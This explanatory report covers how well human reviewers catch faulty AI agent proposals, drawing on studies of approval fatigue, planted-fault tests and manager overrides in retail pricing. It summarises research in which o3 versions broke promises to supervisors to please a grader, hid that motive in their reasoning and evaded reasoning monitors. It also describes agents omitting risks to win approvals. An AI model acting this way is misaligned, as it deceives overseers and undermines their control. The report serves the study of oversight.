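In a study by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong answers by 4, while the full reasoning raised acceptance only of right answers. These results are more favourable than the study's conclusion that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade people without informing them. People did best on wrong answers when they saw arguments both for and against. But each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even a gap of 7 points could be due to chance.

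In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations from a language model clearly helped people judge advice. People answering LSAT questions saw advice from a model that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw only its answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and recovered from 27.5% of the wrong ones. With explanations from a language model, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. With explanations from human experts, they rose less, to 68.3% and 36.2%.

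The two experiments may have had different results because the arguments in one were easier to check. An LSAT question contains everything needed to test an argument about it, whereas a physics derivation is hard to test for someone who could not have written it. Reviewers can likewise check a proposed price cut more easily if its facts are on the screen than if it depends on a statistical model they cannot follow. Even on the LSAT questions, people failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

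More capable models will not necessarily write justifications that are easier to check. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how well readers can tell from a justification whether an answer is right. Its score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases that readers judged correctly and incorrectly without the justification. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to score among the lowest, mainly because readers missed more of their errors. Training on people's preferences between responses also seemed to make errors harder to spot. When readers had been fooled by one model's wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, they caught 71.7% of them after seeing the justification, but this fell to 60.2% once the model had been trained this way.

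Most of the readers in this study were AI models, which the researchers had compared with 19 students. The students judged 83.6% of mathematics answers correctly when they were shown no justifications and 80.9% when they were shown them.

Zhu and colleagues then tried to improve the justifications. Rewriting them in a simpler, more structured or more professional style did not consistently help, nor did making the model sound unsure when its confidence was low. Adding outside information did help. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with alternative solutions and pointed out disagreements. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. The retailer would therefore probably gain more from a separate program that recalculates the agent's figures from the original records than from a better-written explanation.

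### Stated reasons and actual causes

The reasons an agent gives may not be the ones that produced its proposal, because a language model can write a plausible justification for an answer it reached in another way. Readers find this hard to notice. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after the answers were complete. Participants rated 83.0% of these arguments as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with only 56.5% of the reasoning texts that the answering model had produced.

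The agent's actual reason for a proposal matters to the process owner, who has to decide how much freedom to give the agent and so needs to predict what it will propose next. A reviewer can judge a single proposal without knowing that reason. If the stock, the sales and last summer's test justify cutting the chair's price, the cut is a good one whatever led the agent to it. But suppose the agent proposes cuts on garden furniture because reviewers approved many of them last month, and mentions high stock each time. Stock may have been high for every product so far, but the stated reason gives the process owner no warning that the agent will propose the same cut when stock is low.

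The process owner can test a stated reason by changing the fact behind it. If the agent says it proposed the price cut because 100 chairs were left, the process owner can run the agent again on a copy of the data that shows 20, few enough to sell at full price within five weeks. If the agent still proposes the cut but gives a new reason, it was not relying on the stock count.

Reading the reasoning that some models write out before they answer is a weaker test. Monitoring software can search this text for signs of trouble, but a model may be able to evade it. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Google's safety report on that model, which found that the model's reasoning is readable by default. The report also found that the model can often evade such monitoring when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. Suspicious reasoning is therefore a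 good reason to investigate a proposal, but its absence doesn't show that the proposal can be trusted.

### Agents rewarded for approval

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. Nobody can tell whether this has happened as long as the grader rewards the behaviour the developers want.

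Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to expose reward-seeking. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained copies of each version on invented documents that gave opposite accounts of what the grader rewards. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if they said it rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the model became more sensitive during training to what it had been taught the grader rewards.

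The written reasoning did not always reveal when a model was acting to please the grader. In other tests, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of runs but acted to please it in 39% to 42%.

A reviewer in an approval queue can play the grader's role. The graders in this research were automated, so applying the result to human reviewers is an inference, but the incentive is similar. An agent rewarded for each approval gets the same reward for a faulty cut as for a sound one if the reviewer approves both. It can also win more approvals by leaving out the worst plausible case, or by proposing tiny changes that nobody bothers to reject. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) reports a harmless example. In tests with simulated programmers, an assistant limited to short code suggestions had a relatively high acceptance rate, but the resulting programs were not correct more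 often. The researchers suspect that short suggestions are easier to accept.

A company can create this incentive without training a model at all. Suppose the retailer's process owner tries two sets of instructions for the agent. With the first, the agent states the risks of each cut, and reviewers approve 95% of the sound proposals and 25% of the faulty ones. With the second, it leaves the risks out, and they approve 99% of both. The approval rate is 92.2% with the first set and 99% with the second. Before the cost of review, the weekly gains are:

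risks stated: 0.95 × 230,400 − 0.25 × 120,000 = 188,880 euros

risks omitted: 0.99 × 230,400 − 0.99 × 120,000 = 109,296 euros

A process owner who picks the instructions with the higher approval rate loses almost 80,000 euros a week. Judging the agent by the extra profit measured with a randomised holdout would be safer, even though that figure takes longer to get and is less precise.

### Evidence without a verdict

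If arguments for a recommendation persuade people too easily, the software could stop making recommendations. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes that it instead give evidence for and against each option and leave the choice to the person. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies this idea to skin images, showing the evidence for and against several possible diagnoses. For the garden chair, the screen would show the evidence for and against each price (60, 54, 48 and 42 euros) without marking any as the best.

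Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. People who saw evidence without a verdict made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI, but they were also slightly more likely not to use its help when it was right. Bansal and colleagues tested a milder version that kept the recommendation but explained the two most likely answers instead of one. It did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy.

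The retailer could lose more by rejecting sound advice than by accepting faulty advice. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against were 7.1 percentage points less likely to accept a wrong answer than people who saw the model's full reasoning, but also 7.3 points less likely to accept a right one. The same differences would save the retailer 0.071 × 120,000 = 8,520 euros a week on faulty cuts but lose it 0.073 × 230,400 = 16,819 euros a week on sound ones. Exam answers are a poor guide to the retailer's actual percentages. Still, when sound proposals are much more common than faulty ones, making reviewers more sceptical of all proposals can easily lose money.

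Removing the agent's recommendation also makes it easier for people to keep their old habits. Zara's managers apparently kept to their old rule despite the software's advice, and they would have had even less reason to abandon it if the software had suggested no price. The agent also still influences the decision, because it selects the evidence.

Miller accepts that recommendations may work best for decisions made at scale, and 600 price cuts a week fit that description. Evidence without a recommendation is better suited to a decision such as closing a factory, where managers have weeks to weigh the options and the agent has no record of similar cases to justify trusting its choice.

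## How often do reviewers catch a bad proposal?

Review helps a company only if people stop faulty proposals, and the company cannot tell from the approval rate whether they do. At the retailer, 4% of proposals are faulty, so perfect reviewers would approve 96%. If reviewers approve 97% of 600 proposals, they reject 18. Those could be 18 of the 24 faulty cuts, a catch rate of 75% that saves 90,000 euros, or they could all be sound cuts, in which case the reviewers caught nothing and the rejections cost 7,200 euros.

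The catch rate is harder to measure, because it requires knowing which proposals were faulty. In experiments, researchers solve this by planting errors in the proposals, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that companies do the same in their live review queues. It is also necessary to measure how often reviewers reject sound proposals, since a reviewer who rejects everything would have a perfect catch rate.

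### One dangerous command among many routine ones

The largest of these experiments involved Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which used to ask for the user's permission before running most commands. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these requests, for most plans, with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode with human approval.

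A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Requiring approval from both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only six more than the check alone.

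Testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the automated check performed equally well throughout. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because of such fatigue, sending a reviewer more cases can make a system less safe. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the command's timing was random.

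The 13.6% figure may be too low for people guarding their own work. None of the testers' own projects were at risk, and anyone who realised this had little reason to read each request. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. It doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check stopped in this experiment, so the comparison doesn't show how well either of them let harmless commands through.

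In an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic reports that auto mode's check on the agent's actions wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. The check also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic concedes that the check is arguably a step backwards for people who approve every action carefully. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests do not make people behave safely, but points out that the check would still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

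Records of real work show the same pattern as the experiment. Anthropic's safety software flagged some sessions from May and June 2026 for inspection, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

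### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic suspects that many of them click without reading, but the rate could also be this high if users are careful and the agent rarely proposes anything dangerous. Claude Code also presents plans for approval, which describe how it intends to carry out a task before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

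Plans may deserve rejection more often. A plan can be safe and still not be what the user wants, and little work is lost by rejecting it. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who work with programming agents. Asked why they step in, 65% said the agent had misunderstood the task and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach, but only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Misunderstandings and poor approaches are the kinds of problem a reviewer can see in a plan.

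Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe an intention in ordinary language, while a permission request usually shows a line of code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or could have done so. Failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not shown what the command would do (some cases involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run everything in the script. The reports include only cases that somebody noticed and published, so they help explain how review fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

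The number of requests probably matters too. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of permission decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, whereas users receive a plan when they are already thinking about the task.

Nobody has tested these explanations against one another, and they call for different remedies. The retailer should improve its approval screen if commands are hard to read, but send fewer requests if people tire of frequent ones. Price-cut proposals are as readable as plans, but at 600 a week their frequency is closer to that of commands. The 39% is also not evidence that people judge plans well, because some of the rejected plans may have been sound and some of the approved ones faulty.

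### Faults that look like good work

A faulty business proposal usually looks sound, unlike a command that deletes a database, so *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) is a closer comparison. In the study, 36 people used an agent to work on six small programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39%.

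In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better sign than confidence. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Self-described beginners caught 17% of the defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. In another study of people checking AI suggestions, *Bias in the Loop* (2025), attitudes towards AI predicted success better than demographic factors did.

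Visible failures seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. In two other tasks, the agent's code visibly failed the checks. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after such a failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are small, but a reviewer's alertness may fade after a single good proposal. People also caught more hidden defects in the second half of the session (51%, up from 28%), after the researchers had shown them the results of their first three tasks. Practice may explain part of that rise.

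*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested people outside the software industry on tasks closer to office work. Participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overreached and allowed 94.1% of those the task required. Their decisions varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 let the agent announce publicly that the user was travelling. Some may have welcomed the call and approved it deliberately rather than by mistake. It is similarly hard to tell whether approving a business proposal was a mistake, because competent managers can disagree about whether a price cut is a bad idea.

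The table sets these results beside those of Hossain and colleagues, whose volunteers judged whether an agent's actions broke a rule.

| Study | What reviewers had to notice | How common it was | Stopped | Sound actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A clearly dangerous command | Once per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | A defect in code that passed its checks | 2 tasks in 6 | 39% | Not measured |
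| Yan | An action beyond the task | 7 actions in 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | A broken rule | Half of the actions | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | A broken rule | Half of the actions | 75.8% | 14.2% |

Reviewers caught the smallest share of faults in the tasks where faults were rarest, perhaps because people look harder when they expect to find something, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. If rarity does matter, the experiments with many faults overstate how often reviewers would catch a fault in a real queue, where faults are usually much less common. At the retailer, for example, only one proposal in 25 is faulty.

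The retailer's profit depends heavily on which catch rate applies. At Yan's rates, review would prevent 71,520 euros of losses a week, forgo 13,594 euros by rejecting sound cuts and cost 3,000 euros in working time, for a net gain of 54,926 euros. If reviewers rejected sound cuts at the same rate but caught 13.6% of bad ones, review would prevent 16,320 euros of losses and leave the company 274 euros worse off than with no review.

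### Approval over months of reviewing

Experiments last minutes or hours, while a reviewer may work with the same agent for years. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews, made over about seven months, by 400 people who had repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. These reviewers could approve a change, ask for corrections or just comment, so approval rates were much lower than for permission requests. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half.

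The contrast is larger between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews. Approvals of agents' code rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for corrections fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. In January 2025 agents' code had a lower approval rate than people's code, but by June its rate was about 10 percentage points higher. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed about the same, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in approvals.

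Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. Their main argument is that comments fell as approvals rose, and fell most among the reviewers whose approval rates had risen most. They argue that people whose trust had grown for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as closely.

More approvals and fewer comments could reflect better code rather than careless reviewing, because reviewers mostly comment when they see something to correct. Inspecting less is also reasonable when faults become rarer. Yu and colleagues found that approval was more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But people may also learn over time which tasks to give an agent and how to describe them, and then receive better code.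 The study did not measure code quality, so it cannot distinguish justified trust from carelessness. Counting the bugs later found in approved changes would help to do so.

The median time between submission and review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Because this includes waiting, the increase may reflect a growing backlog rather than slower reading. A backlog gives reviewers a reason to approve quickly, whatever they think of the agent.

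The experiment with the 1,053 testers is better evidence of carelessness, at least within one session. Testers refused the planted command less often after 50 requests than at the beginning, although it was just as dangerous, so better proposals cannot explain the change.

At the retailer, a review costs 5 euros and a faulty cut costs 5,000, so even perfect review pays for itself only if more than 0.1% of proposals are faulty. If the share fell below that, the reviewers would be right to stop checking. But they judge the agent mainly by the faults they find. Each reviewer receives 300 proposals a week, of which 12, or 4%, are faulty. With a catch rate of 13.6%, a reviewer would notice fewer than two of these and could conclude that only about 0.5% of proposals are faulty. Careless review thus makes an agent look more reliable than it is, which encourages more careless review.

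### From approving to watching

Many experienced users stop approving individual actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new Claude Code users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions do so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of uninterrupted work), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that they have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise interprets the data as oversight changing form rather than disappearing.

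That interpretation is plausible, but an interruption rate, like an approval rate, does not show whether people stepped in at the right moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave the agent alone in more than 90% of its turns. The comparison may also reflect who keeps using the agent, since people who distrust it are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

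In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without looking closely, such as running privileged commands or reading sensitive files. The share was still 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so people who check the finished product evidently don't always check the steps taken to produce it.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey shows only a correlation, so it does not establish that warnings make people careless. It also relies on self-reported habits, and quick approval can be sensible for a familiar, harmless action.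 Still, it gives process owners little reason to expect that training on AI risks will help reviewers catch more bad proposals. However, developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who leave work to an agent become less attentive and also, through lack of practice, gradually lose the skill they need to judge the result. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because the better a system works, the less prepared its operator is for its failure. Mitchell and colleagues review earlier research and present no new experiment. But if they are right, rest would restore a tired reviewer's attention but not their lost skill. A retail manager who has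 not set a price for two years may read a proposal attentively and still not notice that 48 euros is wrong.

### How far these results apply to business recommendations

Most of this evidence comes from software. In Anthropic's February data, software engineering accounted for almost half of agents' actions, while sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few per cent. But reviewing business recommendations has much in common with reviewing software work. In both, a person answers a long series of requests, most of them sound, without having done the work that would have made the agent's mistakes obvious.

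Business recommendations usually come more slowly, which should help. The retailer allows five minutes for each proposal, whereas people in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues typically decided in 16 to 39 seconds. But each of the retailer's reviewers still handles an average of 60 proposals a day over a five-day week. Anthropic's testers were refusing only 5% of dangerous commands after 50 requests. Nobody has shown whether the number of decisions or their pace causes the decline. A board that considers four factory closures a year is unlikely to suffer from approval fatigue, though its members may still trust the agent's analysis too readily.

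Higher stakes should also help, as higher pay did in the maze experiments, but only if they matter to the reviewer. A reviewer with 60 proposals to clear may worry more about finishing on time than about the company's losses.

Late results probably make business review harder. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, 83% of users whose awareness was known noticed the damage immediately. The retailer has to wait a month to learn how a price cut performed, and even then the weather may explain low sales. Its reviewers therefore rarely get the visible failures and prompt feedback that seemed to help people in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. They can approve thousands of proposals before anyone discovers a recurring fault.

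Business faults also vary more in how easy they are to see. A reviewer who knows nothing about garden chairs would notice a 90% price cut, but not an overestimate of how much a modest discount will raise sales. The retailer's reviewers could catch most misplaced decimal points and almost no bad estimates, so it needs to measure the two catch rates separately.

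## Do managers who can overrule recommendations get better results?

Experiments with planted faults measure how often reviewers stop a bad proposal, but a company also needs to know whether their overrides make money. A few companies have tested this by following managers' overrides in some cases and ignoring them in others. Overrides often lowered sales or profit on average, but some kinds were very profitable. Most of the tests used specialised programs that forecast demand and calculate a price or stock level, and that predate language-model agents.

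### What car-parts buyers knew about new products

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's software used local car registrations, the weather and each product's history to recommend removing poorly selling products from particular stores. The company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations and kept the products on the shelves. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some randomly chosen stores and ignored them in others.

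*In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, an article from Kushwaha's employer, George Mason University, reports that the test covered more than 30,000 products. Stores that followed the buyers were 5.77% less profitable than stores that followed the software. But for products new to the market, following the buyers raised profitability by more than 23%. Most car parts are mature or in decline, so the buyers' losses on those outweighed their gains on new ones.

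The researchers attribute the gains to private information, meaning knowledge that the buyers had and the software lacked. A new part has no sales history for the software to analyse. While a car is under warranty, its owner gets parts from a dealer, who orders them from the manufacturer, so manufacturers see early demand before an outside retailer does. The researchers learned in interviews that buyers regularly discuss this demand with their contacts at the manufacturers. The experiment did not test whether these conversations caused the better decisions. The software may simply have been poor at judging new products, and a rule to keep each one for a year might then have worked as well as the buyers did.

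*A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that randomly assigned 553 workers at a Chinese vending-machine company to three groups. One group had to accept the system's stock decisions, another could override them freely, and the third could reduce the stock of at most two products per machine. Free overrides lowered stock by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides lowered stock by 1.28% without harming sales, because workers chose better products to override. The gains were largest among experienced workers and for new products whose sales were still growing.

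A limit on overrides can help because it makes people keep the ones they are surest of. Suppose the garden-chair retailer's reviewers reject 64 proposals a week, of which four are faulty and 60 are sound. Rejecting the faulty ones saves 4 × 5,000 = 20,000 euros, but rejecting the sound ones costs 60 × 400 = 24,000 euros, for a net loss of 4,000 euros. With a limit of 20 rejections, reviewers who still caught all four faulty proposals would reject only 16 sound ones, and the overrides would gain 20,000 − 6,400 = 13,600 euros. But a fixed limit would be dangerous in a week when one wrong exchange rate spoiled 200 proposals, so reviewers would also need a way to stop the whole batch.

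### Predicting which overrides will pay at Zalando

At Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, software sets most prices and managers can replace them with deeper discounts. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which the company secretly blocked some of these overrides. The managers know their part of the fashion market well and can spot a trend before it appears in the sales data. However, they choose one discount for all countries, while the software sets a separate price for each. Some told the researchers they distrusted the software because they could not see how it worked.

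Before the first experiment, the researchers ranked the overrides by comparing Zalando's forecast profit margin at the manager's price with the one at the software's price. They then blocked a random part of the worse half for 15 days. That half covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries. The second experiment lasted 13 days and covered about 650,000 products in eight countries. In that one, the company blocked every override in the treatment group, whatever its predicted quality.

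| Effect of blocking overrides | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| First test: overrides predicted to be poor | −60% | +237% |
| Second test: all products | −4% (not significant) | −4% (not significant) |
| Second test: products that managers had repriced | −38% | −13% (not significant) |
| Of these, the half with the worse predictions | −21% | +11% (not significant) |
| Of these, the half with the better predictions | −51% | −32% |

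The 237% is the gain relative to the size of the profit or loss at the managers' prices. The study gives no amounts in euros, so the gain may have been small. The last row, which matters more for approval queues, shows that blocking the more promising overrides cut profit on those products by about a third. A company that banned all overrides would have lost that profit.

The software could identify a good override but had not chosen that price itself, perhaps because Zalando limits how far it may change a price in one week and how large a discount it may give, in case a forecast is wrong. Managers can go beyond these limits. Huelden and colleagues think the best overrides came when a manager's knowledge and the forecast both supported a bolder price. They did not test this explanation, and looser limits might have produced some of the same gain without a manager. The experiments were also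 too short to show what Zalando later earned on clothes that stayed unsold at the higher prices.

Zalando has since given people a different task. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, describe a newer system for sales campaigns. For each product, it picks the discount that maximises

long-term profit + α × revenue during the campaign

A higher α means deeper discounts now and less profit later. The system calculates prices for several values of α, and managers choose among them according to the company's strategy. In 23 randomised tests across 12 countries in 2023 and 2024, the new system earned 6% more profit (95% interval 0.8% to 11%) than the old process, in which managers adjusted the software's prices by hand. The new system also forecasts demand by the day instead of by the week, so the difference does not measure the effect of managers'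 adjustments alone. Still, the tests show that a company can take routine price-setting away from managers, leave them the choice between revenue and profit, and earn more.

### Hotel managers who knew a lot and rarely used it

Managers' knowledge cannot affect prices they don't get around to changing. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) studied nine hotels over about 14 months. An outside company recommended a price for each room type and arrival date, and a hotel manager could copy it, enter another price or do nothing. Recommendations changed about once a week, while managers changed a given price about once every 35 days. When managers did change a price, they entered the exact recommended price 84% of the time, and 95% of the time if the recommendation had moved by more than 10%.

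When managers entered a price of their own, they moved it by only 0.72% for each 1% change in the recommendation. To explain this, Garcia and colleagues built a model in which the ideal price change has three parts:

ideal change = x + y + z

The software has x. The manager learns y by giving the price some attention, for example by remembering that the hotel's chef is away. The manager can then copy the recommendation with one click, or do further work to learn z and set a price by hand. Lost profit grows with the square of the gap between the actual price and the ideal one, so a manager who expects a large gap has a stronger reason to do that work.

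The advising company benefits when a hotel earns more, but the manager is the one who spends time changing prices. The company therefore wants more frequent changes than the manager does, and it can encourage them by exaggerating. In the model, it exaggerates by a factor of about 1.2, so the software recommends raising a room price by 12 euros when its data justify a rise of 10. Managers in the model expect this and discount the advice, but the company still would not benefit from honesty. Managers would interpret an honest recommendation of 10 euros as a justified rise of only about 8, and would be more likely to ignore it. The company exaggerates only until the benefit of more frequent changes equals the damage done when managers copy a price that is too extreme.

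The model also predicts what would happen if the software set every price itself. It would then have no reason to exaggerate, but it would use only x. If y and z vary independently of x, then

share of mispricing losses avoided = variance of x ÷ (variance of x + variance of y + variance of z)

For the nine hotels, this share ranges from 4% to 36%. Compared with never changing a price, existing practice avoids only about 1 to 2% of the losses. The same formula implies that managers could have learned at least 64% of what determined the ideal price, but they rarely had time to do so. About 80% of the gain from delegation would come from changing prices more often.

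No hotel handed its pricing over to the software, so these figures depend on the model. The researchers also could not inspect the software, so they inferred the exaggeration from how managers responded to its recommendations. Managers who wrongly distrusted advice that was not exaggerated might behave similarly, although Garcia and colleagues argue that the alternative models they considered fit the data less well. Most of the hotels were small, family-run businesses in resorts, where pricing took up little of the manager's week. In the model, human pricing does better if a manager knows enough and can change prices with little effort.

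### The condition for a useful override

In laboratory research too, an extra judgement can make a decision worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the two together performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Part of that shortfall may be a statistical artefact, because choosing the higher of two measured scores tends to overstate true performance.

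The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One team in the analysis used the same experimental design for three tasks, including identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People were 81% accurate at identifying birds and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while weaker ones cannot.

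Review therefore helps when the reviewer has information the system lacks and has time to use it. The car-parts buyers met both conditions for new products, but for old ones they mostly replaced a good forecast with a worse judgement. Zara's managers may have done the same when they kept to their old rule for clearance prices. The hotel managers had the information but not the time to use it. Even a reviewer who sets worse prices than the agent on average can improve the few decisions on which they have better information.

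This knowledge can be common sense that the agent failed to apply, as when a reviewer stops a retailer from selling a 500-euro coffee machine for 50 euros. For less obvious cases, a process owner can ask reviewers to state the fact behind each override, such as "the supplier will take these chairs back". If overrides with a stated fact make money and those without one lose money, the company knows which kind to encourage.

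Reviewers also need to find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis and found that most were not designed to let people learn. Combinations of people and AI did somewhat better in the studies that told participants the results of their decisions, though the evidence is tentative.

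### How overrides change what the software learns

An override changes today's price and can also change future recommendations if the software learns from sales. Suppose an agent proposes selling the garden chair for 48 euros, a reviewer changes this to 54, and the shop sells 60 chairs. If the software records those sales as made at 48 euros, it will underestimate demand at that price. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) examines this problem for holiday rentals, where managers usually insist on approving prices. Its formal model separates the recommended price from the price guests see.

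Recording the right price does not fully solve the problem, because reviewers choose when to intervene. If a reviewer rejects price cuts whenever a hot weekend is forecast, the chairs sell well at 60 euros, and the software may estimate that price has little effect on sales. To avoid this error, it needs a record of the reviewer's reason or a randomised holdout.

Overrides can also help pricing software learn. Software that always charges the price it currently estimates to be best may never find a better one, and an override provides data on a price it would not have tried. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of a paper by Chen, Cohen, Miao and Wang, reports that people and software together can outperform either alone under certain conditions. The human judgement has to differ enough from the software's to add information, but not be so biased that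 it cancels the software's advantage. Early overrides help mainly by improving what the software learns, and later ones by correcting its errors. This result is theoretical, and a retailer's own reviewers may not meet the conditions.

A company that trains an agent on past overrides should first check which ones made money. If the car-parts retailer had trained its software to imitate every override, the software would have copied the buyers' mistakes on old products along with their good decisions on new ones.

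### What may differ with language-model agents

In experiments, more capable AI has not yet enabled people and AI together to match the better of the two working alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates the work of Vaccaro and colleagues with newer studies, including research on generative AI. People with AI still did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The uncertainty ranges for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so these results do not show that the shortfall has grown.

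Language-model agents could reduce the value of private information in business, because they can read material that older pricing software could not use. An agent with access to buyers' emails might learn from the same supplier about early demand for a new car part, though it would still miss anything the supplier mentions only in person. A reviewer can also explain a local fact to the agent in ordinary language. Once the agent uses that fact in later proposals, the reviewer no longer has an advantage from knowing it.

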